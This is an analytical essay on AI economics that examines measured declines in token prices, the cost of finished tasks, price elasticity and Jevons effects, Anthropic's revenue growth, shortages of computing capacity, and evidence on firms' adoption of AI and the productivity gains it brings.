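Gundlach and colleagues say they got lower estimates than Epoch AI's earlier range of 9- to 900-fold a year because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, covered a later period and included far more models. Token counting doesn't explain the smaller difference from Epoch AI's newer figure of 13, because both studies do it. One likely cause is the mix of capability levels. Prices in Gundlach and colleagues' highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while those in the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, so an average depends heavily on how many high scores it includes. The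 figure of 13 is also within their interval for AIME and just above their interval for GPQA Diamond.

### Do token prices follow training costs?

Du estimated this more directly by comparing the training costs of 18 models with their token prices. A model that cost 1% more to train had a price about 0.43% higher. If cheaper training had the same effect, a tenfold fall in training cost would lower the price by about 63%, since 10^(−0.43) is about 0.37.

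This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few models. Training cost accounts for only 22% of the variation in price, and the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level once Du allows for uneven scatter in the data (p = 0.071). The corresponding 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.90, so a tenfold fall in training cost could accompany anything from a 10% price rise to an 87% fall.

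More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that models that cost more to train are usually larger and more capable, so they also cost more to run and customers will pay more for them. Comparing them with cheaper models therefore doesn't show how prices would change if the same model became cheaper to train. Du reads the 0.43 as a sign that sellers spread training costs over many users, but the square-root rule would give a similar figure, 0.5, even if sellers passed on no training costs.

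That rule suggests a rough upper limit for a forecast. If training becomes ten times as efficient and developers use the whole gain for smaller models in the usual proportions, running costs fall by 68%. Running costs don't fall if developers instead build more capable models of the same size, though the price of a fixed capability can still drop, by less than tenfold, as those models replace larger ones. Multiplying this saving by Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall would count training gains twice, because that figure already includes the effect of past gains.

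### The price of a finished task

Customers who pay per token may not pay less for finished work when token prices fall, because the number of tokens used per task can rise faster than the price of each one falls. For example, if the price falls from $10 to $4 per million tokens while the average attempt at a task grows from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, the cost of an attempt rises from 50 to 80 cents. If the success rate also improves from 50% to 80%, the cost per success stays at $1 despite the 60% cut in token prices.

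An agent's bill can also be hard to predict from the headline price of a token, because providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At low reasoning effort, cached input (text the model had already processed) made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Halving the price of cached input would therefore cut the bill by 13%, and halving the price of output would cut it by 27%.

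*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic cut the price of storing text in the cache by 75%, but the average benchmark task cost $3.69, up from $3.14 with Fable 5, because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The price of reaching a fixed score can still fall rapidly at the same time. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small improvement requires 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference.

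A task that is expensive when models first manage it may not stay expensive. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by helping models make good use of longer outputs, but points out that the cost of a given capability then falls quickly. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, a task that costs $100 at first would cost less than $8 a year later.

Checking the work is harder to make cheaper. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary argued that the full price of a task includes failed attempts and the person who approves the result, and would fall much more slowly than the price of the model's answers. Suppose an attempt costs 50 cents, half of all attempts succeed, and a person spends $4 worth of time checking each one. A success then costs $9. If the model becomes 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, a success still costs about $8.08. Raising the success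 rate to 90% at the model's original price would lower the cost to $5.

Firms can also reduce the number of tokens per task without waiting for a better model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) argues that the software around a model largely determines how much text the model reads and how often it retries. Comparing the cost of a task in two different years is therefore risky unless both figures were measured with the same software.

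### A price index for the whole market

The estimates so far follow either the cheapest model at a given score or the best model available. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure the average price across the market, as a statistical agency might. Agencies usually track the price of the same product over time, but AI companies seldom change the price of an existing model. Most of the improvement comes from new models that do more for a similar price. Zhu therefore used benchmark scores to estimate how prices changed for models of equal capability.

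Between January 2025 and July 2026, this quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The price of existing models fell by only 7%. A 40% annual fall makes tokens about 1.7 times cheaper each year, while Epoch AI's figure for the cost of reaching a given score is a 13-fold fall each year. After three years, the 40% rate would make AI about 5 times cheaper, and the 13-fold rate would make it about 2,200 times cheaper.

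Part of the gap comes from what each study averages. Zhu counts every listed model equally, including many that a customer seeking a low price would ignore. But even the cheapest models above two fixed capability levels became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper each year. Several models had already reached those levels by January 2025, so Zhu's figures may miss the steepest early price falls. Price per token also excludes any saving from a new model that needs fewer tokens to match an older model's score.

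The result also depends on the period. All of the fall in Zhu's main estimate happened in 2025, and the index rose slightly in the first seven months of 2026. Leaving out January 2025 removes the fall in February, when the index first included DeepSeek-R1, and lowers the annual rate of decline from 40% to 35%. Adding August 2026 raises the rate to 52%, but this is misleading because Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived pages, so the list of products changed almost completely. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price didn't change.

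The rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu's tests flagged six as possibly contaminated, meaning that their questions may have been in the models' training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the rate to 29% a year, because the index depends on the gaps between models as well as their order.

Zhu's first version also reported that the price per finished task had stopped falling. The revised version withdraws this claim because all the per-task estimates are too uncertain to show whether prices rose or fell. The estimates also rely on token counts from July and August 2026, so they can't show how any model's token use changed over time.

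### Choosing a price series

A forecaster should choose the series that matches the buyer's decision, because each one is misleading when applied to a different decision.

| Purpose of the forecast | Suitable series | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| When a known capability becomes affordable | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | Assuming that every customer switches to the cheapest model |
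| What a firm will pay if it keeps its current model | Posted price of that model | Missing the savings from switching |
| What the best models will cost | Cost per task of the leading model at each date | Treating better results as a pure price rise |
| Average prices across the market | Quality-adjusted index | Relying on one period or one set of benchmarks |
| Whether AI is cheaper than a worker | Cost per finished task, including retries and checking | Applying old token counts to new models |

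Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year to have a model sort customer emails, a job that cheap models have done well for two years. Next year's bill would be $7,700 at Epoch AI's average rate of price decline, but about $21,000 at its rate for older capabilities. If the firm keeps using the same model, the bill would be $93,000, based on Zhu's figure for existing models.

None of the fixed-score series covers work that no model can do yet. METR (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if a model can reach it. For such work, the forecaster has to estimate when a model will succeed and what its first successful runs will cost before applying a rate of decline to that cost.

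## Estimating how much more people use when prices fall

A lower price can leave AI use almost unchanged or multiply it many times, depending on how strongly customers respond. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a one per cent change in price. If a 1% price cut raises use by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. (Strictly it is −0.5, because use rises when the price falls, but the minus sign is left out here.)

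### When a lower price raises spending

Spending is price times use, so a price cut raises total spending only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, and the price becomes f times lower, then

use grows by a factor of f^ε, and spending changes by a factor of f^(ε − 1).

Spending therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table shows what happens to a customer group that initially spends $100 if the price falls 13-fold, which is Epoch AI's figure for the average yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score.

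| Elasticity | Growth in use | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 2.1-fold | $16 |
| 1 | 13-fold | $100 |
| 1.1 | 17-fold | $129 |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | $361 |
| 2 | 169-fold | $1,300 |

In the first row, a 13-fold fall in price raises use by about 110%. An elasticity describes small changes, and these compound over a fall this large. Simply multiplying the elasticity of 0.29 by the total fall of 92% would wrongly give a rise of only 27%.

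The Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many more uses for the engines. In AI, computing takes the place of coal. If a model needs a tenth of the computing for each answer and the price falls to match, total computing rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Journalists often apply the term "Jevons paradox" to any rise in use after a price cut, but that happens at any elasticity above zero.

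### Comparing tasks and models

The lowest elasticity in the table comes from Anthropic. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 between Anthropic's Claude models and business customers' software. These customers pay by the token, so long tasks cost more than short ones. The researchers matched each exchange to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and compared each task's average cost with how often it came up.

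Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same broad occupational group, accounting for how far people delegated each task to Claude or worked on it together. They found that tasks that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use. Without these adjustments, more expensive tasks tended to have more use. For example, computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up 44% of use. The researchers call their analysis a preliminary exploration and conclude that businesses care more about what a model can do than what it costs.

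The figure is a poor guide to what happens when prices fall, because no price changed in the data. Tasks differed in cost because they needed different amounts of text. Appel and colleagues also measured each task's share of all exchanges rather than total use. If every task became 10% cheaper, total use could double while every share stayed the same.

The sample also leaves out firms that weren't yet customers, and they may respond much more strongly. Suppose ten firms each buy 100 tasks a month. When the price halves, each of them buys 120, and fifteen other firms start buying 60 each. Total use rises from 1,000 tasks to 2,100, an elasticity of about 1.07. Someone who studied only the original ten firms would find an elasticity of 0.26 and wrongly conclude that total spending had fallen.

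Use responds even less to price when the comparison is between models instead of tasks. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. A model priced 10% lower was used only about 0.5 to 0.7% more, an elasticity of roughly 0.06.

But cheaper models are often worse, which hides much of the effect of price. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but had about 1.5 times the use. A low price also seems to do little to increase use when a model can't do the work. Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly 6,000 times the use of Qwen 2 7B, an older and much weaker model that cost about a third as much.

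Aubakirova and colleagues think some cheap, capable models show a Jevons effect. They call Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 "efficient giants". They say that as the cost per token dropped, developers built these models into many products and used them with longer texts and more repeated attempts. They didn't test whether the low price caused this growth, and their data come from one platform and miss much of the use by large companies. They expect customers to become more sensitive to price as rival models become more alike.

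### Following a price as it changes

A better test keeps the model the same and changes only its price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by studying open-weight models, which several companies often run at different prices. They tracked how use moved between these companies as prices changed from day to day, and found elasticities just above 1.

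That is still too high for the market as a whole, because a provider that cuts its price attracts customers from other providers. Suppose ten providers each sell 100 units. One cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise to 111, but 8 of the 11 extra units come from its rivals. If all ten made the same cut, each would gain only about 3 units, an elasticity of about 0.3. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They also warn that they couldn't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. A popular provider may charge more because it is popular, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

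Day-to-day changes also can't show how a company responds to a year of lower prices. Designing a new product or reorganising a department around a cheap model takes time, so the long-run elasticity may be much higher.

OpenAI provided a longer test in 2026, when it discounted two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at its list price. Willison (2026) records price cuts on 30 July of 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. If customers received no other discount, the elasticities would be 7.7 for Terra and 1.6 for Luna. If they paid less than this, both elasticities would be lower.

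Much of this growth came from users switching between models. OpenRouter found that most of the share these models gained came from other laboratories. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that new models usually gain users quickly and level off within weeks, so some of the growth would probably have happened at full price. Average daily use was higher after the discounts than during them, mostly because of a few very large users, as OpenRouter later noted. The low price may have persuaded these users to try the models, but it can't be the reason they used them more after the discounts ended.

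Over a whole year, even more factors besides price affect use. Analysts at the consultancy Bain, cited by Fortune (2026), found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. Spending therefore rose 2.75-fold. Attributing all of the growth to price would give an elasticity of about 2.5, but the analysts say companies also upgraded to better models instead of keeping the savings, and gave agents longer and more complex tasks. With an elasticity of 1.1, the price cut alone would have raised use only 2.1-fold.

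Reports of a price war in September 2026 have the same problem. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that use was rising dramatically as prices fell. OpenAI's new GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna halved the cost for top business customers, and Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, told clients that cheaper tokens were increasing total spending on AI. An elasticity above 1 would produce that increase, but these price cuts came with new models, so the reports don't separate the effect of lower prices from that of better products.

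Mills also reports that use of DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash rose 172% in a week, taking it to the top of OpenRouter's rankings. But rankings change quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten leading models in late 2025 had existed ten months earlier. A new leader may have taken most of its use from the old one.

### What revenue growth implies

Laboratory revenue shows how much customers spend. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the company's filing for its stock market listing. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $1.38 billion for the same quarter of 2025, so revenue grew 12.3-fold in a year.

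The next table compares that growth with the growth expected from falling prices alone. It uses Epoch AI's 13-fold fall and the much slower fall of 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, that Zhu estimated for average prices across the market. The last column shows the factor of growth left over, which must be due to something other than price.

| Price fall in a year | Elasticity | Predicted change in spending | Growth left to explain |
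|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.29 | Falls to 0.16 times | 76-fold |
| 13-fold | 1.5 | Rises 3.6-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 1.7-fold | 0.29 | Falls to 0.70 times | 18-fold |
| 1.7-fold | 1.5 | Rises 1.3-fold | 9.5-fold |

The elasticity would have to be about 2 for price alone to explain Anthropic's growth if prices fell at the faster rate, or about 6 if they fell at the slower one. Neither is close to the estimates of Appel, Aubakirova, Demirer and their colleagues.

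Anthropic may have grown partly by taking business from rivals, but spending has also grown across the market. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion a year at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of it.

#### Better models

The most likely explanation is that models became useful for more work. An elasticity describes how customers respond to the price of a given product, while a better product can raise demand at every price. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model this by giving each customer a minimum quality, below which the customer won't pay for a model at all. In their formula, the price p at which a developer can sell t tokens is

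p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

where q is the model's quality, f(q) rises with quality, and ω and δ are constants. Take an invented case where ω × f(q) is 10, δ is 1 and the price is 4. Customers then buy 6 units. Halving the price raises sales to 8. If the developer keeps the price at 4 but improves the model until ω × f(q) is 20, sales rise to 16.

The example also shows why using a single elasticity over a large price change is risky. In the original case, the elasticity is 0.67 near a price of 4 but 0.25 near a price of 2, because customers are running out of things they want the model to do. Even if the model were free, they would use only 10 units. The 47-fold growth in the first table assumes that customers never run out.

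As prices fell, many customers chose better models instead of smaller bills, which fits the idea that customers pay for quality. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, but the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Three of the four researchers later reported, in a journal article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, that the token-weighted median benchmark score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

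#### New kinds of task

Anthropic attributes its growth partly to products for complex work, such as its programming tool Claude Code, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Much of the increase came from existing customers. The company reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same 12 months, so these customers provided roughly two-thirds of the latest total, if both figures count revenue the same way.

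The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to 11,900, but many of them may be existing customers who spent more. At ninefold growth, a customer that spent $12,000 the year before would now be in that group.

Lower prices can lead to new kinds of task. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that companies redesign their AI agents when inference gets cheaper, giving them longer chains of reasoning, more memory and more tools. For example, a company might pay for one attempt at a task when tokens cost $10 per million, and for 20 attempts with automatic checks when they cost $1. Its token use then rises 20-fold and its spending doubles, an elasticity of 1.3. Using a theoretical model and simulations, Zhang and Zhang show that demand could respond this strongly under their assumptions, but they haven't measured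 whether it does.

This makes it hard to separate the effect of price from the effect of quality. A company may adopt an agent because the model has become good enough to run for hours and because running it that long has become affordable, when neither change would have been enough on its own.

Growth this fast may not last, whatever caused it. Anthropic's revenue rose 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only 1.5-fold between the second and third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that the company returned to an operating loss. In its filing, Anthropic warns that customers could spend less or switch to cheaper models, according to the Tribune.

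### When computing capacity runs short

Customers can use only as much AI as providers have the computers to run. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, saying the company was still short of supply in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon's chief executive expected the shortage to last through 2027. Both companies sell computing and have a reason to describe demand as strong. But a buyer, Hao Yang, head of AI at the software company Splunk, also told Higgins of IT Brew in November 2026 that the industry's constraint was supply, not demand.

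A shortage makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Suppose a provider sells 100 units and cuts its price by 20%. Customers now want 150 units, but the provider has capacity for only 110, so it limits how much each customer can use. Recorded use rises by 10%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.4, while the elasticity of demand is about 1.8. Without limits on use, a shortage would keep the price from falling so far. Tunguz points out that some flagship models have become more expensive even as others get cheaper. Claude Fable 5, for instance, costs $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5. The higher price could reflect scarce computing or a better model.

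Whether computing capacity limits the growth in use depends on why the price fell. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 13-fold price fall raises use 47-fold. If the whole fall came from models that need less computing for each answer, total computing would have to grow only 3.6-fold. That is feasible, since by Epoch AI's figures the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If sellers had instead cut their profit margins, each answer would take as much computing as before, so capacity would have to grow 47-fold. Capacity would run out long before use reached the level customers wanted.

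### From a training gain to a forecast of use

In the earlier calculation, a tenfold gain in training efficiency, used entirely to make models smaller, cut running costs 3.2-fold. If sellers cut prices by the same factor, use rises 1.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.29 and 5.6-fold at 1.5. Spending falls by more than half in the first case and rises by about 80% in the second.

That range is wide. For the first months after a price cut, a figure near or below 1 is safer, because the estimate that best controls for quality is just above 1 and includes switching between providers. A higher figure is plausible over several years because companies have time to find new uses, but nobody has measured one reliably.

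Developers may also use the training gain to offer a better model at the same price. An elasticity can't predict how much usage would then grow, because that depends on what the new model can do that the old one couldn't. The forecaster has to estimate this growth separately for each kind of work. Adding it to a forecast based on an elasticity calculated from past growth, such as the 2.5 implied by Bain's figures, would count the effect of better models twice, because that elasticity already includes it.

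## Judging what else limits adoption by firms

Firms that can afford AI may still change little about how they work. Surveys from 2026 put adoption anywhere from 15% to 88% of firms, largely because "adoption" can mean any of four things: that a firm has tried AI, uses it in some part of the business, has rebuilt its work around it, or earns more because of it. The obstacles differ at each step, so a forecaster first has to know which step a figure describes.

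### Four meanings of adoption

PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88% of small and mid-sized businesses have used AI, but only 44% use it frequently, and 26% use it rarely or never.

The best figures on current use come from the US Census Bureau, which asks employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. For the second half of October 2026, 25.0% said yes, according to a copy of the data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms are further ahead. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

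Far fewer firms have rebuilt their work around AI than use it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). It found that 86% of the businesses used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, or about 15% of all the businesses surveyed. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new methods than most.

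In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on their company's earnings, about the same share as a year before. Even a small effect would count, but the spread of agents among large firms had not yet raised the share.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found even less. They surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. One reason may be how little they use it. Most of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what someone got done in that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

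### Reading the Census series

The Census series is the longest and most regular of these sources, but the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and bookkeeping.

The change made adoption appear to nearly double in five months. Federal Reserve (2026) figures imply a rate of about 9% in June 2025, and the first survey with the new question gave 17.3% that November. For firms with at least 250 employees, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports rates of around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% by February 2026. Some of these firms may really have started using AI in between, but the data can't show how many.

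The second change came in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording. "Yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and "no" from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in "yes" isn't good evidence that any firm stopped using AI.

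The trend is cleanest between the two changes, from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026, when the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, or about 0.7 percentage points a month. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17% to 20% for December to May, which agrees with Kent Applied's copy. If the share kept rising at that pace, half of all firms would be using AI towards the end of 2029, though new technologies seldom spread at a constant pace.

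Firms' plans have predicted adoption well over shorter periods. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that the rate would reach 22% within six months if firms did what they expected. The actual rate in early July was 21.5%.

The Census rate also counts a two-person shop and a national retailer equally. In the working paper, weighting firms by number of employees raises the rate from 18% to 32%. By early October, 41% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. The weighted figure is therefore the better guide to how many workers AI affects, though a firm counts as a user even if only one of its employees uses AI.

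Spending is even more uneven. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp's business customers. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200. The top 1% accounted for 80% of what these businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could grow 12-fold in a year when the number of firms using AI grew by less than 50%.

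### A software company that doubled its output of code

Two studies of programmers show what happens to the gains after a firm adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the shared code.

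The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. But other things also changed over that time, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose use of AI had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting, while the comparison group goes from 20 to 22, the developer's output has grown 1.5-fold and the group's 1.1-fold. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.5 divided by 1.1, a factor of about 1.36.

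This comparison gives a 1.46-fold gain when applied to the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A gain of about 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and a further factor of about 1.3 built up as they used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lower estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

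The extra work seems to be real. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their changes into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The workload then grew at the next stage, code review. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review. The company turned to software for help, and automated reviews rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%, while human reviews fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company had labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than others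 of similar size by the same developer.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes than before. But a defect that takes a year to cause trouble would not appear in these records, and they can't show whether the added code was worth having.

The company set no limit on what developers could spend, so price was not the obstacle. Spending on Claude Code rose 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, but a developer's salary is still many times higher. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case and its results as an upper bound for the industry.

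### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains through to published software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been risky because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

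The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete tasks alone. The table shows how much output rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program published for others to use.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
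|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds separate estimates for different groups of developers, so it doesn't describe any one group that adopted all three. The 30% figure for releases excludes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves.

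Some of the rise in activity may have other causes, because people often adopt a new tool just before a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits. That is well below the 109% for interactive agents, but it suggests that the true effects could be somewhat smaller than those measured.

Demirer and colleagues explain why the gains fade with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula with their values, and with human effort held constant, gives

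growth factor of the next stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where A is the growth factor of the previous stage. If the previous stage doubles, the next one grows by 43%. If it grows tenfold, the next one grows by 59%, and further growth adds almost nothing.

Applying the formula five times converts an increase in lines of code into a predicted increase in releases. Autocomplete's 228% more code should produce about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would produce only about 9% more. In this model, making code easier to write barely increases releases once reviewing and publishing are the constraint. Interactive agents increased releases by more than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with the later stages.

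There may be another constraint after apps are published. The study found more new apps in three of the four software marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which might have benefited more.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

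One explanation for the small effect on earnings is that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a major technology. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a study of electricity in American factories. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share took about another two decades to reach half.

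In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Many owners first used electricity to replace the engine and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and run only the machines they needed. But this usually meant building a new factory while the old one still worked.

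He and colleagues found something similar in code. AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why measured productivity may fall before it rises. Suppose 100 workers each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls from $10 million to $9 million, so measured productivity falls 10%, although the ten workers have created something valuable that the accounts don't record. When they return, output rises to $12 million. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly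 in the shape of a letter J. The three economists estimate that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would have put US productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

An early lack of gains fits this explanation, but it also fits a technology that doesn't work. A forecaster can distinguish the two by checking whether firms are putting a lot of staff time into training and redesign, as they should be on the downward part of the J. If 37% of firms report an effect on earnings and the rest have only bought subscriptions, there is no reason to expect a later rise.

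Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the historical argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of better methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. They also think benchmark scores overstate how useful models are in practice and that making products reliable is part of what takes so long, so they aren't claiming that models are already good enough.

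Appel and colleagues found a possible example of these costs among Anthropic's business customers. A model can do complex work only if someone gives it the right background information, which may be scattered across old databases or known only to certain employees. Some firms may have to make expensive changes to their data and organisation before they can supply it.

### The case that models aren't good enough

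In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that slow diffusion is an excuse, and that firms outside programming get little from AI because models can't do most of the work. He says companies hire people all the time, and a model with a skilled worker's abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because a bad recruit can look like a good one, whereas every copy of a tested model has the same abilities.

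He quotes a similar argument from Steven Byrnes about skilled immigrants, who join an unfamiliar economy without waiting for firms to reorganise. Byrnes reasons that a model with their abilities could do the same.

Patel's other evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, and he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. The gap has since narrowed a lot. Anthropic's sales alone in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about $68 billion a year, two to three orders of magnitude below those earnings. Such fast growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that all firms take decades to adapt, although most of the revenue comes from a few heavy users.

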